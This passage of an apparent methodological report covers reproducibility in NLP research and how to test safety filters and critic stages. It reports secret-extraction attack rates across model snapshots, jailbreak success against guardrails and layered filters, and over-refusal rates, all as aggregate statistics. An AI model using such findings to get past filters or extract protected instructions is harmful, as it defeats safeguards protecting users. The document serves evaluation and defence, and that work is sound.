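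The improvement may be smaller than it looks because the later figures are self-reported. At a machine learning conference in 2019, 38.8 percent of submissions claimed to provide code, but at least one reviewer confirmed this for only 27.7 percent of submissions. Magnusson and colleagues found that 46 percent of submissions claimed to link to their code. If reviewers confirmed the same proportion of those claims, the figure would fall to about 33 percent.

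Authors do not always take checklists seriously. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, studied 3,214 checklists from EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language research. Authors who answer "no" to a question have to explain why, and 45 percent of the explanations in the main track were empty or no longer than ten words. Length is a crude measure of effort, since a short explanation can be complete. On 15.5 percent of the main-track checklists, authors said that a whole group of questions did not apply to their work but answered "yes" to a question in that group. The abstract gives this figure as 6 percent.

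Readers may learn little about an ablation from an honest "yes" to the checklist's question on statistics. The question is whether authors report descriptive statistics and make clear whether a result is a mean, a maximum or a single run. Authors who ran each arm once, and said so, could reasonably answer "yes".

Human evaluations are especially hard to repeat. For *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) planned to have laboratories in several countries repeat published evaluations. They found 177 candidate papers and excluded 61, mostly because these did not report a new human evaluation. Of the remaining 116, fewer than 5 percent gave enough public information for another team to repeat the work, and 59 did not make clear how many people had taken part.

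The team then emailed the researchers behind all 116 papers. Only 39 percent replied, and the team got enough information to continue for only 20 papers. Researchers most often couldn't help because the author had changed jobs and nobody had kept the files. To check the 5 percent figure, Belz, Thomson and colleagues examined another 20 papers at random (*Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, 2023). They got the same share, although 5 percent of 20 is a single paper.

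When Belz and colleagues prepared to repeat six of the experiments, they found flaws in five. Thomson, Reiter and Belz later reported flaws in every experiment selected for the project (*Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*). Some researchers had loaded the wrong system's outputs, excluded participants without a rule, or published incorrect numbers. These faults are more serious than missing details, because ratings of the wrong system's outputs provide no evidence about the right one.

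*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2026), the survey closest to safety research, reviewed 72 papers on language models and security that eight leading conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls, such as test data that leaked into a model's training or inputs too long for the model to read in full. Every paper had at least one. The most common was an unclear model version, which affected 53 papers throughout, and none of those 53 discussed the problem.

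A pitfall does not prove that a result is wrong, as the team's experiments on leakage show. They judged that leakage had occurred, or probably had, in 47 of the papers. When they deliberately trained a small model on a fifth of the test data, its score for detecting software vulnerabilities rose by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, a large inflation. But when they gave seven existing models the first halves of 100 functions and 100 change descriptions from a public vulnerability dataset, no model completed any of them correctly. The team therefore found no evidence that the models had memorised this dataset, even though its contents come from well-known public projects.

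None of the nine pitfalls concerns repeated runs, confidence intervals or significance tests, so the survey does not show how many papers on agents or safety components report these for their ablations. The broader surveys of language research do not count such papers separately. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026), a study of agents that confirm software vulnerabilities, may eventually provide some of this information. It identified 104 relevant papers and preregistered a comparison of the results they claim with the results that a rerun confirms, but it leaves the analyses that need many papers to future work.

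### What happened when researchers repeated studies

Repeating a study gives more direct evidence of whether its results are right. In the 2021 review, Belz and colleagues collected 513 pairs of original and repeated scores from studies that tried to keep all conditions the same. Only 77 pairs, or 15 percent, matched exactly. The paper gives the figure as 14 percent because it also counts 36 attempts that produced no score. About three-fifths of the differences were larger than 1 percent of the original score, and about a quarter were larger than 5 percent.

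Of the 436 repeated scores that differed, 258 were worse than the original and 178 were better. If only chance caused the differences, the two numbers should be about equal. One likely explanation is that researchers published their best runs, and the repeated scores regressed toward the mean. Another is that the second team lacked some detail that made the original system work well. The 436 scores come from only 34 pairs of papers, so the imbalance is weaker evidence than it would be if the scores were independent.

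Whether a reproduction counts as a success depends on who judges it. Four teams repeated the same study of automatic essay scoring and got similarly large deviations from the original scores, but only one of them called its reproduction a failure. A team can avoid this ambiguity by deciding in advance how close the new result has to be to the original.

Repeated human evaluations have given mixed results. In the studies that Belz and colleagues surveyed in 2023, no repeated experiment fully preserved the original ranking of the systems. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) lists a larger set of 26 evaluations that other laboratories repeated once or twice. It measures agreement with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the original and repeated scores as a percentage of their mean, adjusted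 for the small number of scores. By this measure, reproducibility was good (up to about 10) for 8 evaluations, medium (10 to about 30) for 13 and poor (above about 30) for 5.

These figures may be too optimistic for the field as a whole, because the original authors had to supply detailed information before anyone could repeat their work. Researchers who keep their files probably also run more careful experiments.

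Scores can change without changing the conclusion. In one study, two groups rated the readability of questions and answers about children's stories on a five-point scale. The second group's average ratings were 0.6 to 0.9 points lower for all three sources of questions, so the coefficient was 26, which is mediocre, but the sources ranked in the same order. An ablation's conclusion could still hold after a change like this because it depends on the difference between arms.

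Another repetition removed the differences themselves. Two evaluators checked scientific definitions from three systems for factual errors, and two other people later repeated the task. The table gives the percentage of definitions in which both evaluators found an error:

| System | Original evaluation | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16 | 57 |
| GeDi | 33 | 51 |
| DExperts | 67 | 54 |

In the original study, DExperts made about four times as many errors as SVM, but in the repetition it made slightly fewer than SVM. The organisers gave the same task to language models, which found errors in 25, 35 and 85 percent of the definitions and so supported the original ranking. They infer that the original is probably closer to the truth, although models can make the same mistakes as people. A failed repetition therefore does not prove that the first study was wrong, since each study had two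 evaluators and either pair could be unusual.

Evaluations with more evaluators tended to be more reproducible. Of the 14 with at least seven evaluators, 13 had a coefficient below 23. Evaluations that offered few answer options were also more reproducible, and the two least reproducible results came from tasks in which people counted things in a text. These patterns are exploratory because the 26 evaluations differed in many ways, but they suggest that the company should ask several people a simple question about each answer, such as whether it would help someone cause harm.

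### Earlier gains that disappeared

Three well-known cases from before the current generation of language models show how a reported improvement can vanish. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018) tuned several model designs with the same automatic search. The LSTM, a standard design from the 1990s, then outperformed newer designs that had beaten it in published comparisons. Those comparisons had partly measured how much tuning each design received.

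Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, studied programs that learn by trial and error. They trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings and different random seeds, then divided the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups differed significantly, even though only the random seeds were different. At the time, researchers often averaged five runs or fewer.

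The evidence from recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users, is broader. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tried to reproduce 18 neural methods from leading conferences and succeeded with 7. Properly tuned, simple older methods often outperformed 6 of those 7. These 6 results are evidence against the claimed progress, but the other 11 papers show only that the work was hard to reproduce.

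Uneven tuning can also make an ablation misleading. Suppose the company spends a month adjusting its model's instructions with the filter on, then runs a single test with it off. The pipeline without the filter might have done better if an engineer had spent some of that month tuning it. A fair comparison would give both versions the same amount of tuning, or at least report how much each received.

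### Models that change under the same name

Repeating a study that used a commercial model presents a difficulty that the older cases did not, because the provider may have changed the model since. Providers release dated versions, called snapshots, and if a paper gives only the model's general name, readers cannot tell which snapshot it used.

Evertz and colleagues tested how much this matters for security. They put a secret key in a model's instructions, told the model to keep it confidential, and made about 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 types of attack. They repeated this for every snapshot then available under four OpenAI model names:

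| Model name | Successful attacks on each snapshot, oldest first (percent) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.63, 16.11 |
| GPT-4 | 9.56, 8.05 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.81, 2.13, 2.31 |
| GPT-4o | 1.01, 0.10, 0.20 |

The newer GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot leaked the key more than three times as often as the older one, a difference of more than eight standard errors, which chance cannot explain. The differences between the two GPT-4 snapshots and between the two GPT-4 Turbo snapshots could easily be noise. The fall for GPT-4o is probably real but amounts to about nine attacks out of 1,000. These models are all old now, and one large change among four model names is too little evidence to tell how often current models shift. It shows, however, that a shift can be almost three times the size of the company's 4-point effect.

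A second experiment, on detecting hate speech, gave even larger differences. One version of the model caught 82 percent of hateful posts, another caught 41 percent and a third caught 62 percent. The team describes all three as GPT-4 snapshots, but OpenAI released two of them as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1. The experiment is therefore better evidence about papers that use "GPT-4" loosely than about changes to a model whose name stays the same.

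The ambiguity remains when researchers download a model. Developers often compress open models by storing their numbers with fewer bits, which is called quantization. Of the attacks on 4-bit versions of CodeLlama 7B from two common sources, 15 percent succeeded against the version from Ollama and 58 percent against the one from TheBloke. The uncompressed versions gave similar results, 18 and 19 percent. Two papers that name only "CodeLlama 7B, 4-bit" could therefore reach very different conclusions about how well the same defence works.

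### The safety institutes' joint test

Teams testing the same model can get different results because of choices in their testing code. In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested the open model Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. The exercise, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, was meant to compare methods rather than to learn about the model.

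On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore measured an accuracy of 89.9 percent, the United Kingdom 94.8 and the United States 96.4. The institutes shared their code, read the model's answers together, and traced the differences to the rules for extracting the final answer and to limits on the length of the reasoning. Correcting the measurement error raised Singapore's result to 96.2 percent.

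The differences on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, came from deliberate choices. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions, while the American team spent more time on its prompt and had the model reason before it answered. The British team scored 73.3 out of 100, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the American team 82.7. The British and American scores were more than 9 points apart, but their published margins of error were only 0.4 and 0.3 points.

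Each of the three scores describes the model under a particular set of instructions, so none of them is wrong. The institutes responded by reporting a range of results across prompting strategies. They also discussed registering experiments in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. The network has since changed its name to the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and run a joint exercise on agents. In *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), it describes that exercise, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Tests of agents have many more settings on which teams can differ.

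## Testing whether a safety filter works

The number of requests a filter blocks can overstate its contribution to safety. Suppose the company's log shows that the filter blocked 150 of the 200 harmful requests. Only 14 of the 200 got an unsafe answer without the filter, so at least 136 of the 150 blocks stopped requests that the rest of the pipeline handled safely on its own.

### Dividing the credit

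A pipeline's refusals come partly from the filter and partly from the model behind it, but published results often give only the total. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate the two counts without new runs. When a filter blocks a request, the user gets a fixed message and the model never receives the request. Responses that exactly match that message are counted as the filter's refusals, and a judge counts the model's refusals among the rest.

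They put a text filter named WildGuard in front of two open models and sent altered versions of harmful requests from a public test set, 100 for each combination of model and alteration. The researchers had the original wording on file, but a filter in a real product would see only what the user sent. The filter's share of the refusals depended on what they gave it to read:

| What the filter could read | Blocked by the filter | Refused by the model | Filter's share (percent) |
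|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing of the request | 0 | All refusals | 0 |
| The request as the user sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45 |
| The original request | 98 | About 1 | 99 |

A paper that named only the filter, the models and the test set would describe all three settings identically. The last setting cannot occur in a product, but it can easily occur in an experiment because some testing code stores each request in a single field and gives the filter the original wording by default. Zhang and colleagues read the code of four other test programs and found no published number that this mistake had inflated, so they describe it as a hazard whose only confirmed case is their own.

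The model's single refusal in the last setting doesn't show that it had become less safe, because it received only two of the 100 requests. The filter acts first, so any refusal that both would have made counts as the filter's. Separating the filter's refusals from the model's is still useful for finding a filter that does nothing. In one comparison, one protected pipeline refused all 100 harmful requests and another refused 91. The filter made 99 of the refusals in the first pipeline and none in the second.

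### Comparing with an arm that has no filter

A share of refusals does not measure how many unsafe answers the filter prevents. For that, a study needs an arm without the filter. Zhang and colleagues ran one, with these unsafe-answer rates in percent:

| Model and set of requests | No filter | Filter reads the request as sent | Filter reads the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, first set | 57 | 48 | 1 |
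| InternVL3-8B, second set | 39 | 25 | 1 |
| Pixtral-12B, first set | 60 | 44 | 1 |
| Pixtral-12B, second set | 51 | 31 | 1 |

The filter lowered the rate by 9 to 20 points with realistic access, and three of the four reductions were significant. It appeared to lower the rate by 38 to 59 points with access to the original wording. The filter's share of refusals can be a poor measure of its effect. In the first row, it made 45 percent of the refusals, its largest share with realistic access, but had its smallest effect. It blocked 28 requests and unsafe answers fell by only 9, so about 19 of the blocks replaced responses that would have been harmless.

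A different defence, which has the model re-check and sometimes rewrite its answer, did even worse under realistic access. Its largest measured benefit shrank from 63 points to a statistically insignificant 3. The researchers had collected the two figures on different days, so changes in the model could explain some of the gap. When they repeated four of the comparisons in a single campaign, access to the request's original wording still inflated the benefit by 23 to 49 points. Most of the inflation came from the step that rewrites the answer, where the model was now responding to a plainly worded request. The researchers had predicted that the original wording would instead help the defence recognise harmful requests.

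Filter studies also measure two kinds of failure. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate filters, separates the share of harmful requests that pass the filter from the share that end in a harmful response. The two can differ because the model can refuse a request that passes the filter.

Ranking filters by how often they fail to intervene can give a different order from ranking them by how often harm occurs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested six filters on a simulated household robot that follows plans written by GPT-4o. Without a filter, 47.7 percent of episodes with unsafe instructions ended in harm. RoboGuard failed to intervene in 82 percent of episodes, yet harm fell to 23.9 percent. One configuration of EMBGuard failed to intervene less often, in 66 percent of episodes, but harm fell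 only to 31.2 percent.

RoboGuard intervened in 18 percent of episodes, so it can have prevented harm in at most 18 percent, but harm fell by 24 percentage points. At least 6 of those points must have another cause, such as variation between runs or another change that came with the filter's software. Chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the fall in harm exceeded the number of interventions in all five groups of test instructions. Any developer who has a filter's log and a test arm without the filter can make this check.

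A large effect is easiest to establish when the model blocks few attacks without the filter. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, attempts to get harmful answers from the company's model Claude succeeded 86 percent of the time without filters and 4.4 percent with them. Claude's own refusals blocked only 14 percent of attempts, so they cannot account for most of the improvement.

### False refusals

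An unsafe-answer rate means little without the false refusal rate for the same settings, because a filter that refuses everything has an unsafe-answer rate of zero. Zhang and colleagues found that, for one family of models, the configuration with the best safety score refused 74 to 100 percent of harmless requests.

A low false refusal rate also doesn't show by itself that a filter works. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested three filters on 1,805 harmless prompts. Meta's Llama Guard rejected 33 of them, while the other two rejected 1 and 3. The paper attributes the lower numbers to more permissive detection rules, which also let more harmful requests through.

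Current filters differ widely in how they balance missing unsafe text against flagging safe text. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 filters on requests and on the models' answers. The most balanced filter for requests missed 9.6 percent of unsafe ones and flagged 9.1 percent of safe ones. The most balanced filter for final answers missed 10.6 percent of unsafe ones and flagged 14.8 percent of safe ones. Several filters made far more of one type of error than the other, including two versions of Llama Guard that erred in opposite directions.

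These rates depend on how the test set was built. The safe requests came from real conversations and the unsafe ones from a separate safety collection, so a filter could tell some of them apart by style alone. Three language models supplied most of the labels by majority vote, so some of the filter's apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

Most filters produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for blocking. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests and refuses more harmless ones. A study should therefore compare filters at the same false refusal rate. Otherwise the filter that catches more harmful requests may only have a lower threshold.

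In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) applied this rule to a more demanding comparison, between filters and the model's own refusals. They tested 15 open models on 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests, all reworded. The typical model refused 32.1 percent of the harmful requests and 4.5 percent of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 caught 39.5 percent of the harmful requests when its threshold was set to flag as many harmless requests as each model refused.

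The gain of 7.4 points has two parts. Let $q$ be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and let $h_{\text{refused}}$ and $h_{\text{answered}}$ be the shares that the filter catches among the requests the model refuses and answers. The filter's gain over the model is

$$-q\,(1-h_{\text{refused}}) + (1-q)\,h_{\text{answered}}$$

The first term is what a developer would lose by relying on the filter instead of the model's refusals, and the second is what the filter catches that the model does not. Llama Guard 3 caught about 19 percent of the harmful requests that the models answered, which are the ones where a filter is most needed. The published figures imply that it caught about 83 percent of those the models refused, though this is approximate because the figures are all medians across models. Mishra and colleagues also describe a study by Karne (2026), in which filters flagged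 refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones.

A company that adds a filter keeps the model's refusals, so the filter helps only with harmful requests that the model doesn't already refuse. Here those are about 13 percent of harmful requests, so adding the filter would raise the share refused from 32 to 45 percent. The false refusal rate would be between 4.5 and 9 percent, depending on how many harmless requests both the model and the filter refuse.

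Even those 13 points overstate the harm prevented. Mishra and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, and as an answer otherwise. In an audit of 135 responses to harmful requests that had been counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. If the same share of responses to the requests that Llama Guard caught were harmful, the filter would lower the unsafe-answer rate by little more than 1 point. That share may well have been higher, so a study needs to grade the answers in an arm without the filter.

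The false refusal rate also depends on which harmless requests are in the test. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set a filter that reads the model's internal activations so that it blocked 1 percent of 805 general instructions, then tested it on 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to harmful ones. The unprotected model refused 8 of these and the filtered pipeline refused 26. Neither 1 percent nor 26 percent predicts how often the filter would refuse a product's users, who probably send a few such requests among many ordinary ones.

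Developers with a product can measure that rate directly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on its filters, reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from real users, an increase Anthropic describes as not statistically significant. A true rise of that size would still mean about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations and 3,800 in a million.

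### When harmful requests are rare

Test sets often contain as many harmful requests as harmless ones, but most products receive very few harmful requests. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95 percent of harmful requests and blocks 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests:

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
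| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 blocked requests are harmful, or 0.94 percent. This share is called precision. With $\pi$ for the base rate (the share of all requests that are harmful), $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false alarm rate, it is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

On the company's test set of 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, the same filter would block 190 harmful and 2 harmless ones, a precision of 99 percent. The filter is equally good in both cases, so a company can learn almost nothing about its product from precision measured on a balanced test set. The F1 score, another common summary of filter performance, has the same weakness because it is calculated partly from precision.

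The false alarm rate affects precision far more than the detection rate does. Even if the filter caught every harmful request, precision would be only 0.99 percent. To make half of all blocks correct, the company would have to cut false alarms from 1 in 100 harmless requests to about 1 in 10,500. Confirming such a low rate takes a very large sample of harmless requests. The most balanced request filter in Wu and colleagues' comparison had a false alarm rate of 9.1 percent, so only about 1 in 1,000 of its blocks would be correct.

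Companies rarely know their base rate exactly. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates. With a 90 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false alarm rate, it calculates a precision of 47.6 percent if 1 in 100 interactions is an attack and 8.3 percent if 1 in 1,000 is.

A filter with low precision can still be useful. If each of the 95 harmful requests could lead to serious injury, a company might reasonably accept 9,999 false refusals to stop them. The trade-off depends on what a block does to the user. Someone who sends 50 harmless requests a week would be wrongly refused about once every two weeks, which is a nuisance. If the company also suspended the account after each block, more than 99 percent of the suspensions would be for harmless requests.

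False alarms are less disruptive when the response to a flag is milder. When the biology filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flags a request, the product switches to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an update reduced these switches by about 85 percent. Fewer switches help people asking about their lab results, but a looser threshold could achieve the same reduction. Readers also need the share of harmful requests the filter catches before and after the update to tell whether it became more accurate or just looser.

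Checking suspicious requests twice can also raise precision. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that screens all traffic with a check of the model's internal activations, which takes little compute, and sends suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The system adds about 1 percent to computing costs, compared with 23.7 percent for the earlier version. In the example above, the second check would receive 10,094 requests, of which nearly 1 percent are harmful, compared with 0.01 percent of all requests. If it had the same error rates as the first check and its errors were unrelated, it would block about 90 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Precision would rise from under 1 percent to 47 percent, but the system would miss five more harmful requests.

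*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four such systems by their refusal rates in their first week on real traffic. This measures false refusals at the true base rate, which no constructed test set can do. But if the systems went live in different weeks, differences in their refusal rates could also reflect changes in what users asked.

### Filters in layers

The calculation for two checks assumed that their errors are unrelated. Developers who put several filters in a row so that each catches what the others miss often make the same assumption. If one filter misses a share $p_1$ of harmful requests, another misses $p_2$, and their misses have correlation $r$, the share that both miss is

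$$p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two filters each miss 10 percent of harmful requests and their errors are independent, 1 percent of harmful requests get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 percent get past both, because the second filter misses 55 percent of the requests that the first one misses.

Correlation has the opposite effect on false refusals, because filters that wrongly block the same requests annoy fewer users. If each of the two filters also blocks 1 percent of harmless requests, and the same correlation applies to those errors, the totals in percent are:

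| Correlation | Harmful requests that both miss | Harmless requests that either blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

A model and its filter are also two layers of defense. Mishra and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of about 0.6 between the models' failures to refuse and Llama Guard 3's misses. About 55 percent of the harmful requests got past both, compared with the roughly 41 percent that would have if the two had been unrelated.

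Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure the correlation for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old open model that is easy to induce to give harmful answers. The seven included an 8-billion-parameter guard model that checks requests and answers, and filters that look for unusual text. They found that researchers could mean three different estimands by "failing together":

| Estimand | What the test holds fixed | Question |
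|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | The harmful goal, with test inputs tailored to each safeguard | Do the same goals get past both safeguards? |
| Joint failure | The exact input | Do both safeguards miss the same requests? |
| Failure of the assembled stack | Nothing, since the test targets the whole pipeline | How often does a user get an unsafe answer? |

The formula requires the second estimand, and a company deploying the stack needs the third. Testing each safeguard separately and correlating the results measures the first. The first cannot replace the second, because two filters may both fail on the same goal but on different wordings of the request, and each filter would have blocked the wording that got past the other.

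Even with the right estimand, a correlation between two safeguards' failures has to be compared with a baseline. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same test three times on the model with no safeguard. The average correlation between runs in which of the 100 harmful goals succeeded was 0.62, so two safeguards that did nothing would also show a correlation of about 0.62. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The largest was 0.026 above the baseline, which is less than the difference of up to 0.094 among the three baseline estimates. The study therefore found no evidence that any pair failed together more than repeated runs of the bare model did.

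The baseline also needs several runs. On a second model, Llama-2-7B, the first two baseline runs had a correlation of 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. A third run lowered the average correlation to 0.30, which eight pairs exceeded.

Much of the agreement arose because some goals are much easier to get an answer to than others. Adjusting for how often each goal succeeded against the bare Vicuna model lowered the average correlation among the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171. The adjustment helps researchers judge whether two detection methods share a weakness. It does not lower a company's risk, because a request that gets past both filters is equally harmful whether the filters share a flaw or the request is hard to catch.

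On identical inputs, two safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 inputs, so both pipelines returned the model's own answers. This correlation could be mistaken for a perfectly shared blind spot. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend running the unprotected model on the same inputs to show whether a safeguard has any effect.

They measured the third estimand by testing whole stacks. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together allowed unsafe answers in 57 percent of attempts, compared with 65 percent for the best of the six alone. When the six were tested separately, only 47 percent of the goals succeeded against all of them. A forecast based on that overlap would have predicted an improvement of 18 percentage points over the best safeguard, but the stack improved on it by only 8.

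Some of that shortfall is probably prediction noise. The bare model gave unsafe answers in 74 percent of attempts. With that rate and the baseline correlation of 0.62, the formula gives a 67 percent chance that two runs of the bare model both fail. Counting only joint failures therefore appears to remove 7 points of risk with no safeguard present. For the four pairs of safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested as stacks, the forecasts were too low by 7 to 9 points, about what this effect alone would produce.

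Multiplying the six separate unsafe-answer rates would have given a far worse forecast, about 14 percent. Each of those rates already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying them counts the same refusals six times. A developer using the formula should enter the rates at which the filters miss harmful requests, not the unsafe-answer rates of whole pipelines.

The guard model was the only safeguard with a large effect. It reduced unsafe answers from 74 to 3 percent in the main test, but the rate was 19 percent in a second kind of test that used about a thirtieth of the search effort. The second test was also much less successful at eliciting unsafe answers overall, so the guard model's relative benefit there was smaller than a fall from 74 to 19 percent would suggest. A confidence interval around the 3 percent could not have predicted this result, because it accounts for random variation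 in the choice of goals and in the runs, but not for a change in the kind of test. For the same reason, results on a fixed test set do not carry over to people who adapt to the filter.

Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model brought almost no measurable gain in safety and made the pipeline refuse many more harmless requests. Unsafe answers fell from 3.0 to 2.3 percent in the main test, a difference of about two attempts in 300. On the 100 harmless counterpart requests, refusals rose from 26 with the guard model alone to 83 with the full stack. Based on separate tests of the seven safeguards, the expected number was 60. The pipeline refused the other 23 only when the safeguards ran together. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests, the full stack refused 398.

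## Testing whether a critic stage works

A critic that rewrites answers can make them more harmful, unlike a filter that only blocks them, so a test has to count the answers the critic makes worse as well as those it improves. The critic stage also adds model calls and a second attempt at each answer, which could raise the score even if the criticism were worthless.

### Repaired and spoiled answers

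Suppose a critic stage repairs 30 percent of wrong drafts and spoils 5 percent of right ones. Whether it helps depends on how good the drafts are. For 1,000 questions, the outcomes are:

| Outcome | 70 percent of drafts right | 90 percent of drafts right |
|---|---|---|
| Right, kept right | 665 | 855 |
| Right, made wrong | 35 | 45 |
| Wrong, made right | 90 | 30 |
| Wrong, kept wrong | 210 | 70 |
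| Change in accuracy (points) | +5.5 | −1.5 |

Let $a$ be the accuracy of the drafts, $r$ the repair rate and $s$ the spoiling rate. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,s$$

The critic helps only if $a$ is below $r/(r+s)$, which is 86 percent here. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that this limit matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. Even a small spoiling rate can then cancel out a much larger repair rate.

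*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) evaluated self-correction by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult tests. One method repaired 41 percent of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5 percent of right ones, and another repaired 47 percent and spoiled 4.5 percent. At those rates, the first method would help only if fewer than 84 percent of the drafts were right, and the second only if fewer than 91 percent were. The repair rate may not hold for a better model. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to correct.

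In a safety test, a safe answer to a harmful request counts as right. If 97 percent of the company's drafts are already safe, a critic that repairs 30 percent of the unsafe ones must make fewer than 1 percent of the safe ones unsafe to reduce the total number of unsafe answers. A critic that can only accept or reject drafts will not make a safe one unsafe, but it may reject helpful answers to harmless requests, so the company needs a second table for those requests. It can fill in both tables by storing each draft and using it in every arm, then apply McNemar's test to the two rows in which the outcome changed.

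### Separating criticism from a second attempt

A critic stage usually adds two model calls, one for the critique and one for the revision. The revision is a second sample from the model, and its prompt may contain instructions that the first prompt lacked.

Extra samples alone can make a pipeline safer. Suppose the model answers a certain harmful request unsafely in 10 percent of runs and refuses in the rest. If the pipeline samples three responses and follows the majority, the unsafe-answer rate for that request falls to

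$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

or 2.8 percent, without any criticism. Voting works here because the failures are prediction noise. It does nothing for a request that always gets an unsafe answer, and it makes the rate worse if more than half the samples are unsafe.

Each of the following arms tests a different explanation for a critic's apparent benefit:

| Control arm | Question it answers |
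|---|---|
| The model revises its draft without comments | Is a second attempt enough? |
| Majority vote over fresh answers at equal cost | Would plain sampling use the extra computing just as well? |
| The model revises after shuffled or generic comments | Does the content of the criticism matter? |
| One answer to a prompt that includes the critic's rules | Did the first prompt only lack instructions? |
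| A critic built on another model | Does the usual critic share the answering model's errors? |

An uninformative critic serves as a control, just as a dummy instruction file does. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) kept the template, the number of rounds and the amount of feedback the same, but shuffled the faults mentioned in the feedback. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) describes a similar option, in which each task gets the error report from a different task.

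One such control is not enough, as İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, shows. Three small code models retried programming tasks on which eight earlier attempts had failed, for 290 combinations of task and model. Every arm got the same number of new attempts:

| What the model saw | Combinations solved |
|---|---|
| The task only | 26 |
| Its failed code and the test results | 26 |
| Its failed code and generic comments | 11 |
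| Its failed code only | 8 |

Test results were significantly more useful than generic comments, so the content of the feedback mattered. But starting afresh worked just as well as revising with test results. Seeing the failed code apparently misled the models, and the test results only offset this. Without the fresh-start arm, the feedback would have looked like a clear success.

### Early gains that needed the answer key

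Early studies of self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answers, reported large improvements. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced some of them to the use of the answer key. The experiments had stopped revising as soon as an answer was correct, so revision could repair wrong answers but never spoil right ones. Without the key, the gains disappeared (accuracy in percent):

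| Model and test | No revision | Revision that stops at the right answer | Two rounds without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |

If the answer key is used to retry only wrong answers, even random guessing would look like successful self-correction. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so two different random guesses among the remaining four would fix half of the wrong answers on average, raising accuracy from 75.8 to 87.9 percent.

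Huang and colleagues also tested multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. On GSM8K, a debate that produced nine answers per question reached 83.0 percent accuracy, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2 percent. The original debate study had compared debate with a vote over only three answers.

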